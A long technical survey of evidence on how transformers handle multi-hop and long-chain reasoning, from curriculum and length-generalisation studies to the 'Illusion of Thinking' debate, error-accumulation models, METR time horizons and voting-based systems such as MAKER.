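With a curriculum, the model needed only a twentieth as many four-hop questions, not counting the two-hop and three-hop questions in the earlier stages. Simply mixing the lengths didn't reduce the number of four-hop questions needed, which is surprising given the theorem by Wang and colleagues. Mixing may work in the theorem because separate output weights tie each length to a particular layer, while an ordinary language model has to learn that arrangement.

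Yao and colleagues also looked for where a trained model represents each intermediate person. They replaced the activations at the last token with those from another question, chosen so that only one intermediate person differed. Changing the first person had the most effect in the first layer, changing the second had the most effect in the second and third layers, and changing later people affected deeper layers. So the model had learned to do one lookup after another, without the doubling trick.

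They back this up with a proof that, for some sets of relations, the number of layers must satisfy

L ≥ k/(8pdH)

if the attention weights don't depend on which person the question is about. In this formula, d counts all the numbers at a position. The smallest GPT-2, which they used, has 768 of those and 12 heads. With 16 bits per number, the bound requires only one layer for every 1.2 million hops. The evidence that depth has to grow in step with the chain therefore comes from what the model learned, since the proof allows far more hops per layer than anyone would ask for.

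### When no small part of the problem helps

In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) propose a general measure of when training gets stuck, called the globality degree. It is the smallest number of input tokens that together give useful information about the answer, beyond how often each token appears. They conjecture that a transformer trained from scratch can efficiently learn to beat guessing only if this number stays constant as the task grows. They call this obstacle the globality barrier, though some papers call it the locality barrier.

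The main example from Abbe and colleagues is again telling whether the links form one ring of 2k nodes or two rings of k nodes. Any k − 1 links look the same in both cases, so the model has to combine at least k of them to get any information about the answer. A model with 10 million parameters failed to learn the task for k = 7 or more, even after 100,000 updates with 512 new examples each. They also prove that transformers that start with random weights and have no causal mask fail to learn a version with three rings.

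Easier test questions can hide the problem. On random networks of 24 nodes and 24 links, a transformer reached over 80% accuracy after about 2,000 updates, but Abbe and colleagues found signs that it was using shortcuts, such as the fact that nodes with many links are more likely to be connected.

Letting a model write intermediate tokens isn't enough to get past the barrier. Abbe and colleagues extend their proof to transformers that write such tokens but get no guidance in training about what to write. This qualifies the theorems about chain of thought, which show only that useful steps exist. Transformers did learn such tasks when trained on good intermediate steps, provided each step depended on only a few tokens.

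Knowing the individual skills doesn't necessarily make their combination easy to learn. Thomm, Terzic and colleagues (2024) tested this with a word puzzle in *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning Algorithmic Compositions*. The model starts from one word in a list, finds the word that begins with the current word's last two letters, and repeats this from each new word. For each word it reaches, it must output that word's neighbour in the list. The individual skills are copying words in order, copying them in reverse and following the chain.

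They considered four hypotheses about how many examples a model needs to learn the combination:

- a small constant number
- as many as the hardest part needs
- as many as all the parts need together
- even more than that

A LLaMA model with 150 million parameters learned the three parts almost perfectly from 100,000 examples in total. On the combined task, it scored 0% with 100,000 examples, 93% with 500,000 and 97% with a million. Thomm and colleagues conclude that the most pessimistic hypothesis fits best, and that the combined task needs about ten times as much data as relearning every part. If a score of 93% is enough, the factor is closer to five.

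Training on the parts as well as the combined task helped a little. A model trained only on the combined task was behind at 500,000 examples, scoring 74%, but caught up by 750,000. Training on the intermediate results helped much more. A model with 28 million parameters reached 98% with 300,000 examples when Thomm and colleagues also trained its middle layers to predict the words it needed at intermediate steps. The larger model, trained on the combined task alone, scored 0% with the same number of examples.

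### Going beyond the training length

In *What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou and colleagues (2023) conjectured that a transformer trained on short inputs should do well on longer ones if one short RASP-L program solves the task at every length. RASP-L is a small programming language whose operations are easy for a transformer to carry out. Copying a string without repeated tokens has such a program, but parity doesn't seem to. In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang and colleagues (2024) proved a formal version of this conjecture for an idealised learner that always picks the simplest transformer that fits the short examples.

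If the conjecture is right, writing out the steps should help a model trained on short composed tasks solve longer ones. In a single pass, a longer chain needs more layers, so no short program works for every length. If the model writes down each result, one program can handle every step by finding the latest result and applying the next operation to it.

The model still has to find the right place in a text longer than any it trained on. Absolute position encodings give each position its own code, so the model hasn't seen the codes for positions beyond the training length. Relative encodings represent the distance between two tokens, but longer texts can also contain distances the model hasn't seen. Ruoss and colleagues (2023) improved length generalisation by drawing position numbers at random from a much wider range during training.

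Abbe and colleagues got further with a method they call an inductive scratchpad, in which the model computes each new state only from the question and the previous state. This makes late steps look much like early ones. Models trained on 10-digit additions could add numbers of up to 18 digits, and with a different number format, models trained on four digits could add up to 26. For parity, models trained on 30 bits could handle 50 or 55. These gains are much larger than those of earlier methods, but the models hadn't fully learned to add, since they couldn't go beyond 26 digits.

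In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to apply sequences of functions, such as sorting letters or keeping only the vowels. Models that wrote out the intermediate results were almost perfect on new sequences of the training length, but they did well on other lengths only when those were close to the training length.

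Pruthi and colleagues attribute this mainly to module coverage, meaning how well the training data covers the positions and neighbours that each function has in the test. In the tests at new lengths, every sequence had seven slots, and a "do nothing" function filled the empty ones. The input therefore never got longer, but a slot that usually held a real function in training might usually be empty in the test. In separate tests at a fixed length, accuracy also fell steadily as the functions' positions became less like those in training. Among models that wrote out steps, this drop was larger with absolute position encodings than with relative ones. Training data that puts each function in many different positions might therefore help as much as longer examples.

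Models that gave only the final result did much worse. On random lookup tables, these models scored 0% on new sequences even at the training length. They sometimes did well with the letter functions, but largely because different sequences can have the same effect. For example, picking out the most common letter and then sorting gives the same result as just picking it out. With sequences of six letter functions, accuracy was 70% when every test sequence had an equivalent in the training data and 4% when none did. Some earlier reports of models combining functions in a single pass may therefore reflect this overlap.

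Redhardt and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* that larger networks and more data were enough for models to handle new combinations, as long as the training tasks covered the possible combinations well. But a new combination of familiar length is an easier test than a longer chain. Joining separately trained models doesn't avoid the difficulty either. Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale (2026), in *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition*, prove that the combined model can handle longer outputs only under the assumption that each component already does.

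### How far a model extends what it has learned

In *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, Detkov and Thomson (2026) studied how far models draw conclusions from the facts in their training data. Their test worlds have 1,024 places and moves such as "forward" and "right", which lead to the same place in either order. Suppose the training data show that forward from place 1 leads to 0, right from 0 leads to 2, and right from 1 leads to 3. Forward from 3 must then lead to 2.

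A conclusion has a proof depth of 1 if it follows directly from facts in the training data. A conclusion that depends on another conclusion of depth 1 has a proof depth of 2, and so on. Detkov and Thomson trained transformers on pairs of moves, hiding the place in between. The models got 95% of the missing moves right at depth 1, 49% at depth 2, 15% at depth 3 and 5% at depth 4.

Training on longer sequences, with four moves in a row, raised accuracy at depth 2 to 95%, but accuracy at the greatest depths was still only about 20%. Models also learned the conclusions in order, and each extra level up to depth 4 took about twice as many training steps as the one before. They rarely got a conclusion right if they got any of the ones it depended on wrong.

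Each test question asks about a single move, so proof depth isn't the same as the length of a chain in the prompt. The results show how well models combine facts during training, and suggest that written steps can stop them from doing so. When the training sequences also showed the place in between, the models learned every individual move but did no better than chance on the missing ones at any depth. They apparently memorised each move separately because they had no need to combine them.

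### Rewarding only the final answer

Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct final answers can also teach a model to write useful steps. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, proved that this depends on including some short chains in training. Their prompt lists the links of two separate chains and a starting point on one of them. The model writes one point after another until it reaches the end of either chain, and gets a reward if that chain contains the starting point.

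Before training, the model tends to move forward along the chain but sometimes jumps elsewhere. Once it jumps, it is equally likely to finish at either end, so the reward doesn't indicate whether its other steps were good. If it jumps on 20% of its steps, it gets through three steps without a jump about half the time, but through 100 steps only about once in five billion times.

Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that even exponentially long training leaves the model almost unchanged if every training question starts at least some fixed fraction of the chain's length from the end. But if a fixed share of questions starts within a few steps of the end, the model learns to step forward from any point. This is true even when all the training questions start near the end, so training on short chains can replace training on long ones in this setting. The prompts always list both chains in full, though,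 and the proof covers only a simplified one-layer model with some of its weights fixed.

The guarantee is also limited to single steps. The training time needed to reduce the error rate per step to ε grows at most as k²/ε², where k is the chain length. To finish a whole chain reliably, ε has to shrink in proportion to 1/k, so the bound on training time grows as k⁴.

Ran-Milo and colleagues tested the idea on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small general-purpose language model, using systems of equations in which some variables depend on others. They measured difficulty by how much reasoning a problem takes, and tested on problems of difficulty 15:

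| Difficulty of training problems | Accuracy at difficulty 15 |
|---|---|
| 15 only | 52.9% |
| 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

The model did far better after training only on easier problems than after training on problems as hard as the test, but training only on very simple problems failed. The pretrained model still scored 52.9% after training only on hard problems, so it didn't fail as completely as the simple model in the theorem.

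Other experiments suggest that reinforcement learning needs both the individual skills and practice in combining them. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) compared two ways of training a small Llama model. Supervised training on composed questions gave 10% accuracy in the paper's zero-shot test. Teaching the individual skills first, then using reinforcement learning to practise combining them, gave 37%. The second method also did better on questions with four and five hops, which were rare but present in training.

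In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning on single skills often improved those skills but didn't reliably improve performance on tasks that combined them. Training on the combined tasks improved performance on them substantially, while performance on the single skills mostly held steady or improved.

The most direct test of length is *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), which trained models only on chains of three functions and then tested them on chains of up to eight. After supervised training alone, accuracy on new combinations dropped rapidly as the chains got longer. Adding reinforcement learning raised that accuracy by 40 percentage points on average across the lengths tested. The models also got much better at applying single functions, which they had never practised separately.

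Even so, the benefit may not extend to much longer chains. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) found that rewarding final answers helped more with longer combinations than with other kinds of new combination, especially when the length was close to that of the training examples.

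## Whether accuracy collapses or declines smoothly

A model's accuracy falls as chains grow beyond the lengths it trained on, and whether it falls gradually or suddenly is evidence about the cause. If the model can carry out the procedure but makes occasional mistakes, accuracy should decline gradually. A sudden drop to zero would suggest that the model can no longer carry out the procedure once the task reaches a certain size. In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported such a drop in some of the best thinking models of the time, which started a public argument about whether these models reason at all.

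### Four puzzles of adjustable size

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested models on four puzzles:

- Tower of Hanoi: move n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- Checker jumping: swap n red checkers with n blue ones in a row that has one empty space. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
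- River crossing: get n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- Blocks world: rearrange stacks of blocks into a given order.

A program checked every move, and one illegal move made the whole solution wrong. The main comparisons were between Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and between DeepSeek's R1 and V3. Each model got 25 tries at each size and could write up to 64,000 tokens.

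On small puzzles, the models without thinking matched or beat the thinking models and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the thinking models were clearly ahead. On large ones, all the models scored about zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude with thinking was nearly perfect with five disks (31 moves) and close to zero with eight or more (at least 255 moves).

The thinking models also wrote more as the puzzles grew, until they neared the size at which their accuracy reached zero. They then began to write less, although most were far below their token limit. Shojaee and colleagues take this as a sign of a basic limit on how far such models can extend their reasoning.

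They also put a solution method in the prompt for two of the puzzles, and the models still failed at about the same sizes. They conclude that the models have trouble carrying out steps as well as finding them. That seems right for the Tower of Hanoi, but the method for checker jumping was to try every possible move and back up from dead ends. This doesn't tell a model which move to make, and following it by hand can take far more steps than the solution, so it's not surprising that it didn't help.

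The number of moves was a poor guide to difficulty across puzzles. Models solved more than half of some Tower of Hanoi puzzles that take about 100 moves, but failed at an 11-move river crossing with three pairs. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web contains few examples of larger river crossings. Chan (2025) replies in the LessWrong post *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* that solutions for three pairs are easy to find, including on Wikipedia. Models seemed to do much better when Chan used the puzzle's common names, "jealous husbands" and "missionaries and cannibals", instead of describing it with actors and agents. This is weak evidence of shallow learning, since the names don't change the puzzle.

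### Answers too long to write and puzzles without a solution

The most widely shared reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), written mostly by Anthropic's model Claude Opus. Lawsen later said it was meant as satire, according to Kellogg's *Bluesky Thread* (2025), but its main points still deserve an answer.

One explanation is that the models ran out of tokens. A 13-disk solution has 8,191 moves, which at ten tokens per move takes about 82,000 tokens, more than the limit of 64,000. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, estimate eight tokens per move and also put the limit at 13 disks. They say this matches the reported failures, but those began at seven or eight disks, and writing out the eight-disk solution takes only about 2,500 tokens. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, makes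 this objection in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*. Lawsen also accepts in the corrected version that the failures came well before the limit.

Lawsen then argues that models stop early because they expect the answer to be too long. Chan repeated the experiment and found some support for this. With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would write that the task needed too many tokens, give the correct algorithm, and list wrong moves without working them out. This would explain why models wrote less on larger puzzles. It might also explain why Claude's first error sometimes came earlier on larger puzzles, before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with 10.

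*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, July 2025) tested this explanation on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by asking for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the model had reached. Gemini still failed consistently on puzzles with about eight disks or more. It also wrote less per request on those puzzles, even though no single answer had to be long. Answer length therefore can't fully explain either the errors or the shrinking effort. But splitting up the solution doesn't reduce the number of moves that must all be right, so this test can't show whether Gemini could no longer follow the procedure or made occasional slips.

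Two copies of Gemini taking turns did worse, with trouble starting at four disks. In most trials the copies made legal moves back and forth without finishing, which looks more like a failure to plan than a series of slips.

Lawsen's other main point is that some of the river crossings had no solution. It's impossible to get six or more pairs across with a boat for three. Shojaee and colleagues counted these cases as failures but have since removed them, along with Tower of Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 disks. They reply that their main result stands because most models already failed with three pairs.

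Gemini did much better when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave it only solvable crossings. With a boat for four, it reliably got 100 pairs across in nearly 200 trips. It had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three. A boat for four holds two pairs, so one pair can stay aboard and ferry the others over one pair at a time, repeating the same simple pattern. A model can therefore complete about 200 easy steps and still fail at a much shorter puzzle that requires searching for the right moves.

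Several critics also point out that the models could write programs to solve the puzzles. Lawsen ran only a few trials, asking for a function that prints the solution for 15 disks, and the models nearly always got it right in under 5,000 tokens. Khan and colleagues found that OpenAI's o4-mini sometimes declared solvable river crossings impossible when it had to work in text. When it could run code, it tested its first plan, which failed, and switched to one that got 20 pairs across.

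Marcus, like Shojaee and colleagues, answers that a student who uses software to solve an integral hasn't shown that they understand integration. A program for the Tower of Hanoi is also easy to recall, because many textbooks and websites contain one. But these objections concern what counts as understanding. If a model can write the program but can't list the 255 moves for eight disks, it probably has a description of the procedure but fails to carry it out. The failure at eight disks also isn't a limit on every system built from language models. One such system has since completed a 20-disk puzzle, which takes more than a million moves, by choosing each move through a vote among several model calls.

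### How a gradual decline can look like a cliff

The way Shojaee and colleagues measure size makes any decline look steeper. Each additional disk slightly more than doubles the number of moves. If every move has the same chance of success, doubling the moves squares the accuracy. A model that gets 95% of five-disk puzzles right would then score as follows:

| Disks | Moves | Accuracy at a constant error rate |
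|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 95% |
| 6 | 63 | 90% |
| 7 | 127 | 81% |
| 8 | 255 | 66% |
| 9 | 511 | 43% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 18% |
| 11 | 2,047 | 3% |

A constant error rate can make accuracy fall from 66% to 3% over three added disks, without any special change at ten disks. R1's last two scores, 18.2% with eight disks and zero with nine, fit this pattern. A constant error rate would give about 3% accuracy with nine disks, and at that accuracy, 25 tries would all fail about 43% of the time.

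Claude's accuracy fell too steeply for a constant error rate per move to explain. If it was right 95% of the time with five disks, a constant rate would give 66% with eight, but it scored close to zero. With eight disks, its first error typically came around move 40 or 50. An error rate high enough to spoil half the attempts by move 45 would also spoil about 38% of five-disk solutions, but Claude got nearly all of those right. Its error rate per move must therefore have been higher on the larger puzzle, at least after the first few moves.

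Khan and colleagues rightly complain that the original results weren't compared with the curve that a constant error rate per move would produce. In their example, a model with 99.99% accuracy per move would complete only 44% of 13-disk puzzles. The example shows how demanding the long puzzles are, but it doesn't help explain failures at eight disks, where the same model would succeed 97% of the time.

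To check whether random sampling caused the collapse, Shojaee and colleagues also ran R1 at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely next token. It then failed starting at eight disks instead of nine, so the errors don't come only from unlucky sampling. But there is just one eight-disk puzzle, and at temperature zero a model should give nearly the same answer to it every time. Accuracy at each size will then be close to either 0% or 100%, so this test would show a sudden drop even if the underlying curve were smooth.

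### Errors that add up to a threshold

Raju and Netrapalli propose a mechanism that keeps accuracy flat at first and then makes it fall steeply but smoothly. Each step in a long sum requires attention to only a few digits, but the model also gives some weight to irrelevant ones. These small errors shift the list of numbers that the last layer outputs away from the correct values. The model chooses the token that best matches this list, so a small shift doesn't change its choice. Once the shift passes some threshold, another token matches better and the model writes the wrong one.

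The paper considers the largest error anywhere in an answer of length c and assumes that this error has q independent components, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σc^α. The exponent α is 1/2 if the errors from different tokens are unrelated, because they partly cancel, and 1 if the same few tokens keep producing the same error, because the errors then add up in full. The paper uses α = 1.

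The answer is correct if the sum of the squared components is less than the square of the threshold, τ². Writing r for qσ²/τ², the probability of this is

accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

Here γ(s, x) is the incomplete gamma function, the integral of tˢ⁻¹e⁻ᵗ from 0 to x, and Γ(s) is the same integral taken to infinity. The formula has two adjustable numbers, r and q. The noise rate, r, determines how long a task can get before accuracy falls, and q determines how steeply it falls. Raju and Netrapalli interpret q as roughly the number of wrong tokens that could plausibly replace the right one.

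For q = 2 the integral is simple, and the formula becomes

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²))

If r is 0.0001, rc² equals 1 at a length of 100, where accuracy is 1 − 1/e, or 63%. The next table compares this curve with two others that also pass through 63% at length 100. One has a constant error rate of 0.46% per step. In the other, the error rate grows in proportion to the number of steps already taken.

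| Length | Threshold formula | Constant error rate | Rising error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100% | 89% | 97% |
| 50 | 98% | 80% | 89% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% | 16% |
| 400 | 6% | 16% | 0.07% |
| 1,600 | 0.4% | 0.07% | practically 0% |

The threshold curve stays near 100% for longer than the constant-rate curve and then falls faster. It could fit Claude's results better, since with q = 2, a curve that is at 95% at 31 moves falls to about 4% at 255. But at very long lengths, the threshold curve falls more slowly than either of the others.

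This slow tail follows from the formula. When x is small, e⁻ᵗ is close to 1 over the whole range from 0 to x, so γ(s, x) is approximately xˢ/s. With s = q/2 and x = q/(2rc^(2α)), accuracy is then proportional to

(c^(−2α))^(q/2) = c^(−αq)

The paper's main text gives the exponent as −2αq, which is twice the correct value given in its appendix. The table confirms the appendix's version. With α = 1 and q = 2, accuracy should fall as 1/c², so doubling the length should eventually cut accuracy to a quarter. The main text's exponent would cut it to a sixteenth. From a length of 200 to 400, accuracy falls from 22% to 6%, which is already close to a quarter.

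### How well the formula fits

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, all with thinking turned on. They used about 200,000 prompts, usually 200 for each length and model. The eight tasks were reversing a list, repeatedly multiplying and adding small numbers, the list task from *Faith and Fate*, the Tower of Hanoi, ordinary addition, addition by a prescribed method, binary addition, and multiplication by 7,869.

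Their Tower of Hanoi test avoids the doubling problem. They used ten disks throughout and asked for only the first c moves, which let them increase the length gradually. The prompt gave a rule for finding each move, and the disks had randomly ordered labels so that a memorised solution wouldn't help. Accuracy followed the formula, and the fitted values imply that it fell to 50% at about 37 moves for R1, 69 for Flash and 130 for Pro.

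Extending R1's fitted curve to 255 moves gives an accuracy of 0.2%, but Shojaee and colleagues measured 18.2% for a complete eight-disk puzzle. The random labels may have made each move harder, or R1 may have partly remembered the usual solution. The fitted numbers are for one model and one prompt, as Raju and Netrapalli acknowledge, and don't apply to other versions of a puzzle.

The formula fitted well in nearly all of the 24 combinations of task and model. Flash was less accurate than the formula predicts when reversing short lists, and the formula failed completely for Gemini Pro on ordinary addition. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that Pro uses different methods for numbers of different lengths, which would make its errors irregular. When they told Pro to follow a fixed digit-by-digit procedure, its accuracy followed the formula.

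The interpretation of q as the number of directions for errors is less convincing than the fit. For repeated multiplication and addition, q was 13.9 for Flash, 2.8 for R1 and 1.0 for Pro, although the same wrong answers were available to all three. For Pro's addition with the fixed procedure, q was 0.56, and it's hard to see what half a direction would mean. The results also don't establish how the errors add up, because on average α = 1/2 fits as well as α = 1, and the best value is 0.74.

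Raju and Netrapalli report that a constant, independent error rate fits their data badly, but they don't publish a measure of how badly, and a curve with two adjustable numbers would usually fit better than a curve with one anyway. Still, a constant rate can't produce their steepest results. Flash's accuracy on the repeated multiplications fell from 90% to 10% between about 83 and 137 steps, according to the fitted formula. With a constant error rate, the number of steps would have to increase 22-fold for accuracy to fall that far.

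That rules out a constant rate for Flash on this task, but it doesn't show that attention errors are the cause. Anything that makes later steps less reliable could steepen the curve, including self-conditioning. Raju and Netrapalli didn't measure errors in attention directly. Their best evidence for the mechanism comes from a prompt that has the model turn numbers into polynomials. This labels each digit with its place, which should make the right digit easier to find. According to the fitted values, the prompt raised the length at which Flash gets half its products right from about 8 digits to 17. For Pro with the ordinary prompt, that length was 12. But the new prompt also divides the calculation into smaller steps, which might help for other reasons.

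They present the formula as an alternative to the idea that reasoning collapses. The formula shows that a steep drop in accuracy needn't mean a model has lost the procedure. In several tests, the prompt contained the procedure and accuracy still fell smoothly.

### Half-lives and human hours

For practical work, the best-known evidence on length comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. It measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. A model's time horizon is the length at which it succeeds half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, found that a constant rate of failure per minute of human work explained METR's early results well. If T is the time horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is then

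2^(−t/T)

The time horizon T works like a radioactive half-life, in that the chance of success halves each time a task gets longer by T. Ord suggests that long tasks consist of many smaller ones and that failing any of them fails the whole task. When Ord wrote, it was unknown whether the same pattern holds for other kinds of task.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Horizons rose from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours for public models, on a newer, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. If Ord's formula still applied, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of just under nine hours, and 99% of the time on tasks of about 23 minutes.

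METR fits a different curve, in which the chance of success is 1/(1 + (t/T)^b) for some steepness b. Both curves pass through 50% at t = T but can differ widely elsewhere. With b = 1, a model would complete 20% of tasks four times as long as its horizon, compared with 6% under Ord's formula. A time horizon alone is therefore a weak predictor of a model's reliability on much shorter or longer tasks.

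It is also weak evidence about the error rate per step, because an hour of human work isn't a fixed number of steps. A programmer may spend an hour making 60 simple changes or looking for one bug, and a model may make the changes easily but be unable to find the bug. Longer tasks may also be harder because they require more planning or more obscure knowledge, not just because they are longer. And an agent that can run tests has many chances to notice and fix a mistake, while a model solving a puzzle fails if it makes one illegal move.

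Ord's curve could arise without any random slips. Suppose a model always completes some tasks and never completes others. If the share of tasks it can complete halves with each additional 27 hours of task length, its average success rate follows 2^(−t/T) exactly, but no single task has a 50% chance of success, and retrying a failed task would not help.

### Data that would tell the curves apart

Repeated attempts at the same question could separate these cases. If slips are independent and all questions are equally hard, a model that is right 63% of the time should get the same question right twice in a row 40% of the time. If the question alone determines the outcome, the model should get it right twice in a row 63% of the time. The threshold formula predicts a figure closer to 63%, because it treats the error as depending on the particular input. The two attempts wouldn't always agree,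 since a thinking model writes different intermediate text each time.

Telling the curves apart takes the fewest questions when chains are short. At length 50, the threshold formula in the example predicts 98% accuracy and the constant rate predicts 80%, a difference that 200 questions would easily reveal. At length 1,600, both predict that 200 attempts will usually produce at most one or two correct answers. With 2,000 attempts, the threshold formula predicts about eight correct answers and the constant rate about one.

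The chains also need steps of equal difficulty, and their length should increase in small amounts while everything else stays the same. Recording where each attempt first goes wrong would provide more information than the final score. With a constant error rate, a model that has made no mistakes so far is as likely to make one at step 10 as at step 500, however many steps remain. If models instead make their first mistake earlier when the task is longer, as Claude sometimes did with 12 disks, neither a constant rate nor a threshold for accumulated errors is enough to explain the decline.

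## Whether errors along a chain can be caught

A long chain can still succeed despite occasional errors if something corrects them, but a model rarely recovers from them by chance. A system built around the model can test each step before starting the next, either by asking the model the same question several times or by using a separate checker.

### One move per call

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, the system that completed the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi. Each call to the model covers a single move. The prompt contains the rules, the last move, the current position of the disks and a procedure for choosing the next move. The model should move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the last move didn't involve it. Otherwise, it should make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is. The model replies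 with the move and the new position, which an ordinary program copies into the next prompt.

MAKER has the model generate each move several times and accepts the first answer that is k votes ahead of every other. Before counting votes, it discards replies that are longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, since both suggest that the model's reasoning has gone wrong. About 0.1% of short replies were wrong, compared with about 10% of replies longer than about 700 tokens. In one long reply, the model missed that disk 1 was on top of disk 2, so it found three legal moves when under the procedure there should have been only one. It kept returning to this contradiction until it reached the token limit.

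Meyerson and colleagues used OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, a small non-reasoning model, and required a margin of three votes. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. With at least three replies per move, this took more than 3.1 million calls. The shortest reply in the first round of voting had 256 tokens, so the model generated at least roughly 800 million tokens. They chose gpt-4.1-mini because they expected it to save thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models they considered.

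The error rate per move stayed about the same with more disks. In the Apple experiments, Claude's error rate per move was higher on larger puzzles, but it had to write the whole solution in one answer. The models and prompts differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the growing text, rather than the number of disks, made the moves harder.

### Why a margin of three or four is enough

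Suppose each reply is right with probability p, and all the wrong replies agree with each other, which is the worst case for a vote. With a margin of three, the right answer might win by the sequence right, wrong, right, right, right, which has probability p⁴(1 − p). If we swap every vote, the wrong answer wins, with probability p(1 − p)⁴. The first sequence is (p/(1 − p))³ times as likely as the second. Every other pair of sequences has the same ratio, because the winner always finishes exactly three votes ahead. For a margin of k, the odds in favour of the right answer are therefore

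(p/(1 − p))ᵏ to 1

At 99% step accuracy and a margin of three, the odds that the vote picks the correct answer are 99³, or 970,299, to 1, so it fails about once in a million steps. Over 1,048,575 steps, the expected number of failures is 1.08, and the chance of having none is e^(−1.08), or 34%. A margin of four raises the odds to about 96 million to 1 and the chance of a perfect run to 99%. Without voting, the chance of a perfect run would be about 1 in 10⁴⁵⁷⁷.

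A margin of three was enough for gpt-4.1-mini because its error rate was well below 1%. With that margin, a model needs about 99.64% accuracy on each step to have a 95% chance of a perfect run.

To complete s steps with probability t, the expected number of failures has to be at most ln(1/t). For long chains, this means that

k ≥ ln(s/ln(1/t)) / ln(p/(1 − p))

rounded up to a whole vote. The margin grows only with the logarithm of the length. At 99% accuracy, one extra vote is enough for a chain 99 times as long. This table shows the margin needed for a 90% chance of a perfect run:

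| Steps | 99% step accuracy | 90% step accuracy | 60% step accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 5 | 23 |
| 1 million | 4 | 8 | 40 |
| 1 billion | 5 | 11 | 57 |
| 1 trillion | 7 | 14 | 74 |

If each vote is right with probability p and an answer wins once it leads by k votes, each vote increases the right answer's lead by 2p − 1 on average, so a step takes about k/(2p − 1) votes. For a million steps, that is about four votes per step at 99% accuracy, ten at 90% and 200 at 60%. In theory, even a mediocre model could complete the task with enough votes.

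The same calculation explains why MAKER uses one call per step. If each call covered m steps, two replies would support the same answer only if they matched on all m. Meyerson and colleagues show that the total cost then grows in proportion to 1/pᵐ⁻¹, where p is the accuracy on each step. At 99% accuracy, the total cost is 2.7 times as high with 100 steps per call as with one, and about 23,000 times as high with 1,000.

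### What voting depends on

Voting over repeated samples reliably corrects errors only if the right answer is the most likely one at every step. Suppose the model is right 40% of the time on some step and its wrong replies all agree. Sampling until one answer leads by three votes then picks the right answer only 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten lowers this to 2%. High average accuracy across steps doesn't help, because a single step like this is enough to ruin a chain of a million steps.

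The formula also holds only if repeated replies don't share errors. Meyerson and colleagues ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 steps and found no step that it got wrong both times. This shows that most errors were random, but the test was too small to find a few unusually hard steps among a million, and the full run did contain some. When a program repaired badly formatted replies instead of discarding them, the first two votes were both wrong on far more steps than the one or two expected by chance. Discarding suspect replies removed many of these cases. The worst remaining step took 18 votes because the model sometimes read a stack of disks from the wrong end and tried to put disk 13 on disk 14, which was at the bottom.

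Everything a call needs must also fit in a short prompt. For the Tower of Hanoi, that is a list of 20 numbers and the last move. Voting protects only the steps it covers, so in Pai and Xian's MD5 experiment, votes on the arithmetic couldn't prevent mix-ups between rounds.

Finally, someone has to divide the task into steps. Meyerson and colleagues wrote the procedure for MAKER themselves, so its success is little evidence that models can plan. In a preliminary experiment, they had copies of gpt-4.1-mini break multiplications into smaller problems and vote on how to divide them, how to solve the parts and how to combine the results. With enough votes, the system got every 5-by-5-digit product right and 95% of the 6-by-6-digit ones. That is encouraging, but textbooks describe many ways to split up a multiplication, so the model may not have had to devise its own.

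### When a model keeps making the same mistake

The Tower of Hanoi is unusually well suited to voting. Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tried the same approach on checker jumping in *LEAD*, with a complete strategy in the prompt and a separate call for every move. Most moves were easy, but on larger boards o4-mini and GPT-5.2 got a few wrong more than half the time.

They call this the no-recovery bottleneck. Each call receives only the current position, so if an earlier call got that position wrong, nothing in the prompt reveals it. Voting doesn't help either if the model usually makes the same mistake. Their alternative, LEAD, did much better on most of the larger boards:

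| Model | Checkers per colour | Moves | One reply per move | Voting, margin of 3 | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
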